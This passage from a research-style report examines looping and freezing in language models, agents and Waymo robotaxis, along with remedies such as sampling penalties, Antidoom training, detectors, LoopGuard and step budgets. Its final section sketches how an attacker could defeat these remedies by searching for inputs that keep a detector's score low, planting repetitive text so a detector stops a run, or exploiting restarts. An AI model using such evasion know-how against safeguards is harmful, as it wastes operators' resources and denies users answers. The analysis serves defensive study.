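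| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100.0% |

The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard scores in the last three rows come from a news report, Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. ARC Prize lists 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 without naming the harness. That figure presumably comes from the adapter, since the model's Standard score is 81.2%.

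The 99.9% score was widely shared alongside the 7.8% scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores come from different harnesses. On the same harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase.

OpenAI had complained about the official setup in July. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, that setup discarded the model's reasoning after each action, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 38.3% when OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed old context. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level under the official setup, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with the new settings. Although the title refers to tripled scores,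 38.3% is nearly five times 7.8%, so the two percentages may refer to different sets of games. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted such settings as fair if they are available to every customer and were not developed for the benchmark.

With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting, compared with 62.7% at the highest setting under the Standard harness, which suggests that many of the failures came from lost memory. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) gives further evidence from a much simpler program, an untrained search method that kept a map of the game states it had reached. It solved a median of 30 of 52 levels in a preview of the benchmark, far more than agents built on the leading language models of the time. An agent without such a record can easily repeat a useless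 action in the same state.

High scores in unfamiliar games could still reflect practice with the genre. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 was the first model Anthropic developed after the format became public. On Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of interactive puzzle games, the model improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. It stated the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before making a move, but scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning considers this consistent with training on similar games, though the test cannot show what data Anthropic used.

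Hand-written help is even less likely to carry over. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 used a hand-built harness and scored 97.1% on a known game but 0% on an unfamiliar game. This is severe brittleness, but much of it comes from the strategy that people wrote into the harness, so the result is weak evidence of what the model had learned.

Skill at one kind of new puzzle also does not guarantee skill at another. ARC Prize's results include several smaller models that do well on the two older benchmarks in the series, in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples, and very badly on the games:

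| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.8% |

These models may have trained on many puzzles in the older format, or the games may require abilities that the puzzles don't, such as exploring and remembering. With the adapter, the leading models score above 90% on all three benchmarks, so a model can be highly skilled at both the older puzzles and the games. ARC Prize does not consider the result proof of general intelligence, because the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike most situations outside a test.

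## Loops and freezes in deployed systems

Benchmarks limit how long a run can last, but a deployed system has a limit only if a developer sets one. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (July 2026) is the most systematic check of whether developers do. For the study, researchers searched the source code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that could run indefinitely if the model didn't end them.

### Agent programs without a working limit

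The projects were Python applications on the code-sharing site GitHub, totaling 33 million lines of code. The researchers' program, IAL-Scan, reads code without running it. It maps how each project's model calls and tool calls lead to one another, and under what conditions. It then looks for cycles that could repeat a costly step or keep lengthening the stored conversation, and checks whether a limit covers the whole cycle. It found 340 candidates in 264 projects. A language model, GPT-5.5, filtered out those that looked harmless, and two of the researchers read the remaining 74. They confirmed 68 loops in 47 projects, or about one project in 140.

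| How the loop arises | Confirmed loops |
|---|---|
| The program retries after an error or a rejected result | 17 |
| The model keeps requesting tools | 16 |
| Several agents keep answering one another | 14 |
| A workflow leads back to an earlier stage | 9 |
| Messages set the agent off again | 7 |
| One agent runs, delegates to or evaluates another | 5 |

One of the loops is in a virtual assistant that the chip maker NVIDIA published as a blueprint for developers. The program prompts the model and checks whether the reply contains text or a request for a tool. If the reply contains neither, the program adds the line "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and prompts the model again, with no limit on the number of attempts. If the model always returned an empty reply, this check would never end the loop. However, each attempt lengthens the conversation, which may eventually exceed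 the model's context window, and the resulting error might end the loop.

Another project, LiteRAG, keeps asking a model for a plan until it gets one that it can read and that passes a check, ignoring every reading error. In both projects, the loop is in ordinary code around the model and continues for as long as the model keeps failing. A more reliable model would set off such loops less often, but only a limit on retries would rule them out.

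A limit can also be in the wrong place. Suppose an agent may take at most ten turns, but a second agent evaluates the result and sends it back whenever it finds a fault. The number of ten-turn rounds then has no limit. IAL-Scan counts such a cycle as uncovered. Six of its 74 alerts were false because a limit existed but was hard to find, such as a default of three iterations built into the framework.

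All 68 loops lacked a strong limit by definition, because the researchers confirmed a loop only if no such limit covered it. They also didn't run the programs, so the study shows that these loops could run, but not that any did. The researchers inferred the damage they list, mainly wasted model calls, from the code. They cite reports from developers as evidence that such loops do occur. In one from 2026, an agent looped until its framework's step budget, a recursion limit, stopped it.

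The true number of unlimited loops is probably higher than 68. When the researchers ran two general-purpose tools based on language models on the same 264 projects, they found seven more loops. Nobody looked for missed cases in the other 6,285 projects. When the researchers repeated the filtering step, GPT-5.5 kept only 64 and then 60 of the 68 confirmed loops. The researchers also did not count agents that get stuck in ways that can't be seen in the code, such as an agent that keeps rewording a failed plan.

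### Repeated steps in records of agent runs

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,642 records of actual runs from seven systems in which several language-model agents work on a task together. They sorted the failures into 14 kinds, of which repeating steps was the most common, at 15.7% of all labelled failures. Failing to recognise when to stop made up another 12.4%, about twice the share of stopping too early (6.2%).

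These are shares of failures, so they do not mean that 15.7% of runs got stuck. The tasks came from benchmarks, and a language model did most of the labelling. On their project page, Cemri, Pan and Stoica equate step repetition with looping, but an agent may repeat a step and still finish. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same categories to agents that carry out investigations. With Gemini 3 Flash, repeated steps appeared in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed ones, so some repetition may be a normal part of exploring a problem. The paper also gives 15.7% as the overall share of repeated steps, but its figures match those of Cemri and colleagues exactly, so this is probably not an independent measurement.

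Agents fail in many ways besides looping. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) reports four recurring patterns from a manual review of 900 records. Only one includes loops, along with malformed tool calls and poor recovery from errors. In the other three, agents guess how a database is organised without looking, replace a missing item with a plausible alternative, or are misled by irrelevant data. Being misled by irrelevant data comes closest to brittleness. An agent that fails in one of these three ways may not get stuck, and can go on to deliver a wrong result.

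The software around the model also causes many of the problems. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes 22.0% of reported issues to the coordination and execution of agents and 14.7% to memory, mostly lost context and inconsistent records of the system's state. These categories cover far more than loops, but an agent that has lost the record of a step can easily repeat it.

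### Chatbots and coding agents

In one widely shared example from 2025, Google's Gemini was struggling with a coding task, called itself a disgrace to its profession and its species, and then repeated "I am a disgrace" dozens of times. That August, Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google DeepMind, called this an "annoying infinite looping bug" that the company was working to fix. Google told the news site Ars Technica that the bug affected less than 1% of Gemini's traffic and that some updates had already addressed it.

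Calling it a looping bug describes what happened but doesn't explain it. The text moved from varied self-criticism to one fixed sentence, much like the statement loops that Duan and colleagues examined. Its emotional tone drew attention, but models can also loop on neutral text, as when one of the Gemma models got stuck on "Volans", the name of a constellation.

Later that year, users found that asking ChatGPT and other chatbots for the seahorse emoji could produce a long series of corrections. There is no such emoji, although many people remember one. A chatbot would reply that the emoji existed, print a fish or a horse, retract it and try again. This is a semantic loop, though many of these answers eventually ended on their own.

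The programmer Theia Vogel looked for the cause inside an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. Its internal state seemed to combine "seahorse" with "emoji", as it would for an emoji that exists. The last step can only produce existing tokens, so the model printed something similar. Of the public cases described here, this is the only one in which an outsider has linked the failure to something a model had learned. The explanation accounts for the wrong emoji better than for the repeated attempts, which may continue because each wrong emoji prompts a correction while the model still treats the seahorse emoji as real.

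Developers who build on Gemini have reported more ordinary loops. By early 2026, they had described Gemini 2.5 Flash getting stuck in tool calls when a request combined tools with a fixed output format, and Gemini 3 reasoning endlessly. One developer was advised to raise the temperature to 1.

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, has had a similar problem. *Agent Enters Infinite Reasoning Loop During Normal Usage*, a user's post on Cursor's forum about a version from March 2026, describes an agent that repeated the same reasoning and never answered. The same input always triggered the loop. According to the reply, this was a known issue with Auto mode, in which Cursor chooses the model, and the software's loop detection sometimes missed loops in the thinking text. The reply advised the user to stop the agent, start a new chat and try choosing a specific model.

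Starting a new chat is sensible advice because it removes the repeated text. Pipis and colleagues found that such text can trap even a model that rarely loops, so switching models in the middle of a loop might not help. The post doesn't identify which model was looping, so we can't tell whether the fault lay in one model or in how Cursor used several.

### Robotaxis that circled or stood still

The best-documented cases on the road involve Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. A robotaxi service combines learned components, such as those that recognise other road users, with maps, route planning, dispatch software and remote support staff. A fault in any of these can make a car circle or stop.

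In December 2024, a video showed an empty Waymo car repeatedly circling a roundabout in Arizona. The video is good evidence of an action loop, but footage from outside the car cannot show whether it misread the road or followed a faulty route. No public account appears to identify the component at fault or exactly what ended the loop.

The same month, a Waymo car in Scottsdale, Arizona, kept circling a car park while taking Mike Johns to the airport. Johns filmed his call to customer service, in which the employee said she would try to pull the car over but seemed to have trouble stopping it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Los Angeles man is trapped in circling Waymo on way to airport* (2025), Waymo said the car then took him to his destination after a delay of about five minutes. The company blamed a software glitch, which it said it had since fixed. It did not say what had ended the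 circling or whether the glitch was in a learned component.

In May 2026, residents of Battleview Drive, a dead-end street in Atlanta, complained about empty Waymo cars that drove in, turned around and left. The local station WSB-TV broke the story. One resident counted 50 cars between six and seven in the morning, and according to Good Morning America's *Empty Waymo vehicles swarm Atlanta cul-de-sac* (2026), the first ones had appeared about two months earlier. BGR's *Driverless Waymo Taxis Are Bugging Out In Atlanta*, citing CBS News, adds that a resident filmed cars driving faster than the speed limit.

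The count does not show how many different cars there were or whether any one of them was stuck. The fleet may have kept returning to the street without any single car being caught in a loop. Waymo told FOX 5 Atlanta that its cars wait in busy areas to respond quickly to demand, and that it had worked with its fleet partner "to address this routing behavior". According to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Why a fleet of self-driving Waymo SUVs flooded a quiet Atlanta street*, the company did not explain what had sent the cars there. The most likely explanation is a faulty instruction about where to wait or which way to go. A car following such an instruction could return to the same dead end without making any driving errors.

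The OECD's *Waymo Self-Driving Cars Cause Safety Concerns in Atlanta Neighborhood* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a monitor of AI incidents, attributes the incident to a malfunctioning AI system. It bases its claim of AI involvement on Waymo's cars relying on AI to navigate, which does not show that a learned component was at fault.

Robotaxis may also have frozen in the same street. The motoring site ClubAlfa reports that after a resident put up a sign to warn the cars about children, some struggled to complete their U-turn and up to eight stood in the cul-de-sac at once. If this is accurate, it is the clearest evidence of brittleness in any of these robotaxi cases, because a small change in the surroundings stopped the cars. But ClubAlfa is a minor outlet, and the sign may simply have taken up space that the cars needed to turn.

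The largest freeze happened on 20 December 2025, when a power cut knocked out many of San Francisco's traffic lights. Waymo cars stood still at junctions and added to the congestion. The company suspended its service, had cars pull over or return to their depots, and resumed the next day.

Waymo later explained the freeze. Its cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But they sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go, and the power cut made many cars ask at once. If employees could answer 100 requests a minute and 120 arrived each minute, 600 requests would be waiting after half an hour. A car that asked then would have to wait six minutes for a check that normally takes seconds, and it could block a junction while it waited.

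On this account, the immediate cause was a shortage of human answers. A learned component may have decided when a car should ask for help, but Waymo did not name one. The company said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. The freeze still resulted from distribution shift in a broad sense, because Waymo had introduced the checks when its fleet was smaller, and they failed when conditions affected many cars at once.

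### What public reports cannot show

Incidents can occur steadily even when the failure rate is very low. At the time of the Atlanta complaints, Waymo was making over 500,000 trips a week. If one trip in a million ended in a loop, there would be a new case every two weeks on average. Reports may also increase simply because the cars are driving more. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that the company has expanded to 15 US cities and that its cars keep encountering situations they are not prepared for. New cities bring both more trips and less familiar streets, so a count of incidents is not enough to separate the two effects.

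Even Google's figure for Gemini, less than 1%, is little help in estimating the risk to an individual user. Out of a million requests, it could mean 9,000 failures (0.9%) or 10 (0.001%). Google also did not say whether the bug was more common in difficult coding tasks, where a user would presumably notice it most.

People are more likely to post a failure if it is funny or alarming, and the first version of a story may be exaggerated. Johns first wrote that he had missed his flight, and the Los Angeles Times repeated this before both corrected it to say he had nearly missed it.

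Outsiders rarely have the information they need to find the cause. In the Cursor case, the person who replied asked for the request number to trace what had happened on the company's servers, which other users cannot do. Even access to the code is not always enough. In the study of open-source multi-agent systems, 27 of the 128 unsolved issues involved problems that were hard to reproduce.

*MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, found that failed runs often finish without an error signal. Language models used as judges also disagreed about why a run had failed, even when they had the system's final response and the correct answer. A loop is easier to notice than a plausible wrong answer, so loops are probably overrepresented in public reports relative to wrong answers. But loops can also go unnoticed, because a step limit may end one with only a message that the request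 timed out.

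## Trials of remedies for looping

Developers can counter loops by changing how the software picks each token, by changing the model's training, by intervening during a run, or by acting from outside the model. Counting loops is not enough to judge any of these remedies, because a run that no longer repeats itself may still fail to finish, and a remedy may harm runs that would not have looped.

### Changing how the software picks tokens

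The simplest remedy is to raise the temperature, which usually makes loops rarer and requires no change to the model. Pipis and colleagues call it a stopgap because it leaves the model's learning errors in place. A higher temperature can also lower test scores, though looping can hide this effect. Liquid AI, a company that develops small language models, trained one of its models to loop less and compared its test scores at several temperatures. Before this training, scores improved as a higher temperature reduced looping, according to Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (2026). After it, scores were best close to temperature 0 and fell at temperature 1. In this model, at least, randomness seems to have helped mainly by preventing loops.

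A repetition penalty lowers the score of every token that has already appeared, usually by dividing positive scores by the penalty and multiplying negative scores by it. Suppose a repeated token has a score of 6, a new one has a score of 5, and all other tokens have negligible probability. At temperature 1, the repeated token has a probability of 73%. A penalty of 1.15 lowers its score to 5.2 and its probability to 55%. A penalty of 1.3 lowers its score to 4.6 and its probability to 41%, so greedy decoding now picks the new token.

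The penalty applies equally to useless and necessary repetition. Program code has to reuse the same names and commands, and a table needs the same separator in every row. Lazaridis and colleagues found that a penalty of at least 1.15 reduced looping in several cases, but at 1.3 one of the smaller Gemma 4 models could no longer write Rust code. In 22 of 30 attempts at one request, it ran to the output limit while its syntax got steadily worse. After using the command "writeln!" several times, it switched to "writable!", which does not exist. The penalty also turned "I cannot help with that" into "I cannot help with thus". The code was unaffected at 1.15, and the largest Gemma 4 model did not have this problem in the Rust tests.

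A penalty can also be too weak to end an established loop. If the repeated token has a score of 12 and a new, unpenalized token has a score of 5, a penalty of 1.3 leaves the repeated token with a probability of almost 99%. A frequency penalty solves this by subtracting a fixed amount for every earlier appearance. At 0.5 per appearance, the repeated token falls behind after 15 appearances, but full stops and words like "the" may fall behind too. A presence penalty subtracts its amount only once, however often the token has appeared.

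In *Word Salad Chopper*, Xie, Zhong and colleagues (2025) measured how the three penalties affect the accuracy of the distilled Qwen 7B at temperature 0.6 on GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH-500 (competition problems).

| Penalty | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.8% | 90.8% | 37.9% | 43.4% |
| Repetition | 86.1% | 87.2% | 25.8% | 49.5% |
| Presence | 89.6% | 89.8% | 41.7% | 48.5% |
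| Frequency | 78.5% | 43.8% | 13.3% | 36.9% |

Xie and colleagues conclude that penalties are too volatile to use. Their results support this for the frequency penalty, but the presence penalty lowered accuracy by at most one point on two tests and raised it by four and five points on the others. Those gains may be due to chance, since five points on GPQA Diamond are only ten questions. The comparison covers only accuracy, so it does not show how many loops each penalty prevented.

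### Training models to loop less

Sean Welleck and colleagues introduced unlikelihood training in 2019, before reasoning models existed. Ordinary training rewards a model for giving the correct next token a high probability. Unlikelihood training also penalises it for giving probability to unwanted tokens, such as those that would repeat earlier text. An unwanted token with probability p adds a loss of −log(1 − p), which is 2.3 when p is 0.9 but only 0.1 when p is 0.1, so the training most strongly discourages the repetitions that the model is most likely to produce. As with a repetition penalty, someone has to decide which repetitions are unwanted.

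Another option is to change the examples a model learns from. Pipis and colleagues tried this in their second maze, where small but persistent errors had kept sending the model back to the same dead ends. In the new training walks, each of the five corridors began with a probability of 20%. Once the walk had explored a corridor, its probability fell by ten percentage points, which the unexplored corridors shared. After one failure, the failed corridor had a probability of 10% and each of the others 22.5%, so errors of a few points could no longer make the failed corridor the most likely choice.

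With greedy decoding, which uses no randomness, the average number of visits to the most-visited corridor fell from 11.84 to 1, so the model never entered a corridor twice. Accuracy rose from 44% to 100%, with no visible downside. But the maze suits this method unusually well, because a corridor that fails once will always fail and each corridor has its own label. In a real proof, a failed approach may be worth retrying if it failed because of a slip, and the same approach can reappear in different words. The change also doesn't teach a model to make choices it finds hard, and a hard choice caused the loops in the first maze. For such cases, Pipis and colleagues suggest adding short hints to the training texts at the points where the student struggles.

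Developers can also train a model against its own loops. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking* (2026) describes how the company did this for a reasoning model small enough to run on a phone. At first, 15.7% of the model's responses looped, and training on examples of good reasoning lowered this only to 15.0%. The company then had the model write six answers to each prompt and trained it to prefer the best one to a rejected one. If any of the six looped, the company used a looping answer as the rejected one, even if another answer had a lower score. This reduced looping to 4.3%. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for repeated word sequences reduced it further to 0.36%. That last stage also rewarded the model for good answers, so the penalty may not account for all of the final drop.

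The company's later method, Antidoom, targets the single token at which a loop begins. It has four steps:

1. The model answers prompts that tend to cause loops, and a program looks for passages that occur at least four times in a row.
2. The program finds the token that starts the first repetition.
3. It collects up to 20 other tokens that the model considered likely at that point.
4. Training makes the model prefer those tokens there, while keeping its other probabilities close to their old values.

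Loops mostly started with ordinary words. In an early version of the model LFM2.5-2.6B, "the" started 11% of loops, "So" 5% and "Wait" 3%. Suppressing such words in general would damage the model's reasoning, so its developer keeps the most common ones from dominating the training set.

By Liquid AI's own measurements, looping on hard mathematics and coding prompts fell from 10.2% to 1.4% in LFM2.5-2.6B and, under greedy decoding, from 22.9% to 1% in Qwen3.5-4B. Both models' test scores rose. For LFM2.5-2.6B, collecting the examples took about an hour on eight processors, and training took one to two hours on one.

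Lazaridis and colleagues tested the method independently by training Qwen3.5-4B in the same way and giving it 400 new prompts. They compared the result with their own remedy, which needs no training and permanently alters selected neurons, in this case by reversing the effect of 100 of them. They counted loops with both Liquid AI's detector and their own, which detects somewhat different forms of repetition.

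| Version of Qwen3.5-4B | Loops, Liquid AI's detector | Loops, Lazaridis and colleagues' detector | Runs that ended on their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 181 | 74 | 95 |
| 100 neurons altered | 104 | 42 | 166 |
| Antidoom | 0 | 0 | 189 |

Antidoom removed every detectable loop and preserved the model's scores on seven other tests, but 113 of the 181 runs that had originally looped still reached the token limit. Some of these may have been making progress and needed more tokens, while others may have been repeating the same ideas in different words. Removing loops can therefore give users far fewer additional answers than the fall in the loop rate would suggest.

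Antidoom is also easy to overdo. When Lazaridis and colleagues trained for a full pass through the examples, 23 to 26 of the 400 runs looped and six of the seven test scores dropped sharply. The method did not help one of the Gemma 4 models, which looped in 18 of 96 runs both before and after training. The procedure had yielded only 2,080 training examples for that model, compared with 20,000 for Qwen.

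Altering neurons had mixed results in the Gemma 4 family. Loops fell from 46 to 12 in 384 runs on requests that the researchers had not used to choose the neurons. In the smallest model, reversing a single neuron removed all 13 loops from the 128 runs used to find it, but only reduced loops from six to four in 96 new runs. The number of new runs that ended on their own also fell, from 90 to 81. When the researchers allowed longer outputs, the two larger models often replaced verbatim loops with endless self-correction, possibly because altering neurons cannot supply missing facts.

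### Detecting a loop while the model writes

Researchers can wait until a run is over before deciding whether it looped. In *When Reasoning Goes Astray*, for example, Zhang and colleagues do not count a repeated equation as a loop if the run then ends normally. Software that intervenes during a run must act before the outcome is clear, so it will sometimes interrupt useful work.

Word Salad Chopper, a method by Xie and colleagues, uses a simple classifier to detect repetition from the model's internal state at each blank line between paragraphs. The researchers trained the classifier on 1,000 reasoning texts per model. After two repetitive paragraphs in a row, or five if they are very short, the software cuts off the text. It then adds the sentence "I can find a clearer solution if I focus on the core problem" and gives the model another 4,000 to 8,000 tokens. The checks add at most about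 0.4% to the running time.

For the distilled Qwen 7B, the classifier correctly classified 90% to 94% of paragraphs under greedy decoding and 78% to 94% at temperature 0.6. The table shows the effect on complete runs of that model.

| Test | Temperature | Average tokens, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0 | 4,925 → 3,399 | 87.6% → 86.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0 | 12,974 → 6,027 | 44.9% → 42.4% |
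| MATH-500 | 0.6 | 3,597 → 3,215 | 90.8% → 90.4% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.6 | 15,305 → 12,239 | 37.9% → 36.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.6 | 6,201 → 5,345 | 43.4% → 43.4% |

The savings are much smaller at the higher temperature, which weakens Xie and colleagues' claim that a model is unlikely to escape once repetition starts. Under greedy decoding, 82% to 98% of the paragraphs after the cutting point were repetitive, depending on the test. At temperature 0.6, only 22% were repetitive on MATH-500 and 14% on AIME, so most of the text after the supposed trap was new.

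The second attempt is needed to preserve accuracy. At temperature 0.6, cutting the text without a second attempt lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 89.8% to 78.2%, so the software must have stopped some runs that would have reached the right answer, at least one in nine of all runs. Allowing a second attempt restored accuracy to 89.7%. A false alarm therefore does little harm if the model can continue, but much more if the alarm ends the run. Some runs fell into a new loop after the cut.

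Duan and colleagues try to raise the alarm before any text repeats. For each sentence i, a classifier turns the model's internal state into a score x, which is higher when the state resembles a loop. The detector keeps a running total,

S_i = max(0, S_(i−1) + x_i − r),

where r is the average score in normal runs. Suppose r is 0.5 and six sentences score 0.2, 0.9, 0.4, 1.5, 1.7 and 1.6. The total is then 0, 0.4, 0.3, 1.3, 2.5 and 3.6. If the alarm requires a total above 1 for three sentences in a row, it sounds at the sixth. One unusual sentence is less likely to set it off than a lasting change.

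In tests on eight reasoning models with greedy decoding, the detector predicted 64% to 76% of statement loops, on average 1,300 to 1,900 tokens before the text began to repeat. It gave a false alarm in 24% to 34% of normal runs. When a single sentence above the threshold was enough to trigger an alarm, it predicted 72% to 86% of loops, but false alarms rose to 40% to 62%.

The false alarm rate, which Duan and colleagues describe as low, would be a serious problem in ordinary use. Their test sets contained equal numbers of looping and normal runs. Suppose instead that 50 of 1,000 runs loop. With the distilled Qwen 7B's detection rate of 74% and false alarm rate of 24%, the detector would catch 37 loops and interrupt 228 normal runs, so only about one alarm in seven would be right. The test also didn't measure the detector's effect on accuracy, which would depend on what the software did after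 a warning. Xie and colleagues' results suggest that it should not simply stop the run.

LoopGuard, by Xu and colleagues, removes repetition from the model's cache of earlier results once it has started. It checks the last 256 tokens for three signs: few distinct tokens, text that compresses well, and a series of very confident predictions. If at least two are present and the repetition persists, it deletes the repeated text but keeps the start of the prompt, a sparse sample of the older text and some recent tokens. If the loop soon returns, it keeps less of the recent text.

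The researchers tested LoopGuard on two models with about 1 and 1.7 billion parameters, using greedy decoding and prompts written to cause loops. Their benchmark, LoopBench, is unrelated to Duan and colleagues' benchmark of the same name. LoopGuard reduced the share of runs that looped from between 93.5% and 100% to between 1.3% and 2.7%, and the average output from about 2,500 tokens to about 1,400. The timing of deletions from the cache was important, because 80% of runs still looped with a version that deleted parts of it throughout the run.

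These rates probably overstate how well the method works. Xu and colleagues count a run as a loop only if it nearly reaches the limit of 2,500 tokens, contains few distinct tokens and shrinks to a small fraction of its size when compressed. LoopGuard's warning signs use the same thresholds for variety and compression, so it acts directly on the measures used to judge it. For these prompts, the researchers also report only repetition and length, not whether the answers were right. To check for harm, they used questions about long documents, where the score was 53.6 with the guard and 50.5 with an ordinary full cache. Answers to such questions are usually only a few words long, so this is weak evidence about whether the guard harms long texts that need repetition.

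### Limits and help from outside the model

A step budget ends any loop without detecting it, but it must be large enough for long runs that would succeed. Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs are stuck forever, while the other 950 would end on their own after an average of 6,000 tokens. If the lengths of those 950 runs follow an exponential distribution, the share that needs more than B tokens is e^(−B/6000).

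| Budget in tokens | Valid runs cut off | Tokens used by stuck runs |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 250 | 0.4 million |
| 16,000 | 66 | 0.8 million |
| 32,000 | 5 | 1.6 million |

Raising the budget from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens lets 61 more valid runs finish. It uses about 1.2 million more tokens, or 19,000 for each additional run. This may be worthwhile for a difficult proof but not for casual questions. Real run lengths may have a longer tail, in which case the higher budgets would cut off more valid runs. Long runs also tend to come from hard problems, so a tight budget does the most damage where a reasoning model is most useful. An operator should therefore base the limit on the lengths of successful runs on its own tasks.

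An agent can often stop looping sooner if the software checks for actions repeated in the same state. This check can wrongly flag an agent that is only waiting for a download, so waiting needs its own time limit. A check that requires states to match exactly would also miss a loop on a web page that displays the current time, because the page keeps changing.

Restarting with a fresh context removes the repeated text that helps keep a model in its loop. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of looping, two attempts will both loop only 0.25% of the time. Under greedy decoding, however, the same prompt leads to almost the same text, so the second attempt needs some randomness or a different prompt. A restart also discards useful work, and an agent without a reliable record of what it has done may send the same email twice.

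People can judge whether a run is still making progress, but they can review only so many cases. In the example based on Duan and colleagues' detector, staff would have to review 265 of every 1,000 runs to find 37 loops. Waymo ran into a similar limit during the San Francisco power cut, when too many of its robotaxis sent requests for help at once.

### Remedies against an attacker

None of these trials tested a remedy against an attacker who knew how it worked. Most used problems, lists or coding tasks on which models loop by accident. Xu and colleagues wrote prompts to cause loops, but they did not try to get past LoopGuard. The results for penalties, training, altered neurons and detectors therefore show how well these remedies deal with accidental loops, but an attacker might find ways around them.

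These remedies have some predictable weaknesses. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that LoopGuard may miss a model that repeats an idea in different words. A request for an endless list of new names could also keep a model writing without incurring much of a repetition penalty or setting off a detector. Antidoom's training uses loops produced by its own prompts, so it may not work against loops that start from strings of random tokens. If a detector uses the model's internal state, an attacker with a copy of an open model could search for inputs that keep the warning score low.

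An attacker could also exploit a loop detector by planting repetitive text in a document. The detector might mistake the model's correct quotation of that text for a loop. If the detector then ends the run, the user gets no answer even though the model never looped.

A step budget is the exception because its guarantee holds for any input. An attacker who knows that the limit is 16,000 tokens can use all of them but no more. However, the limit has to include restarts. If the software allows three more attempts of 16,000 tokens each, a single malicious request can use 64,000.
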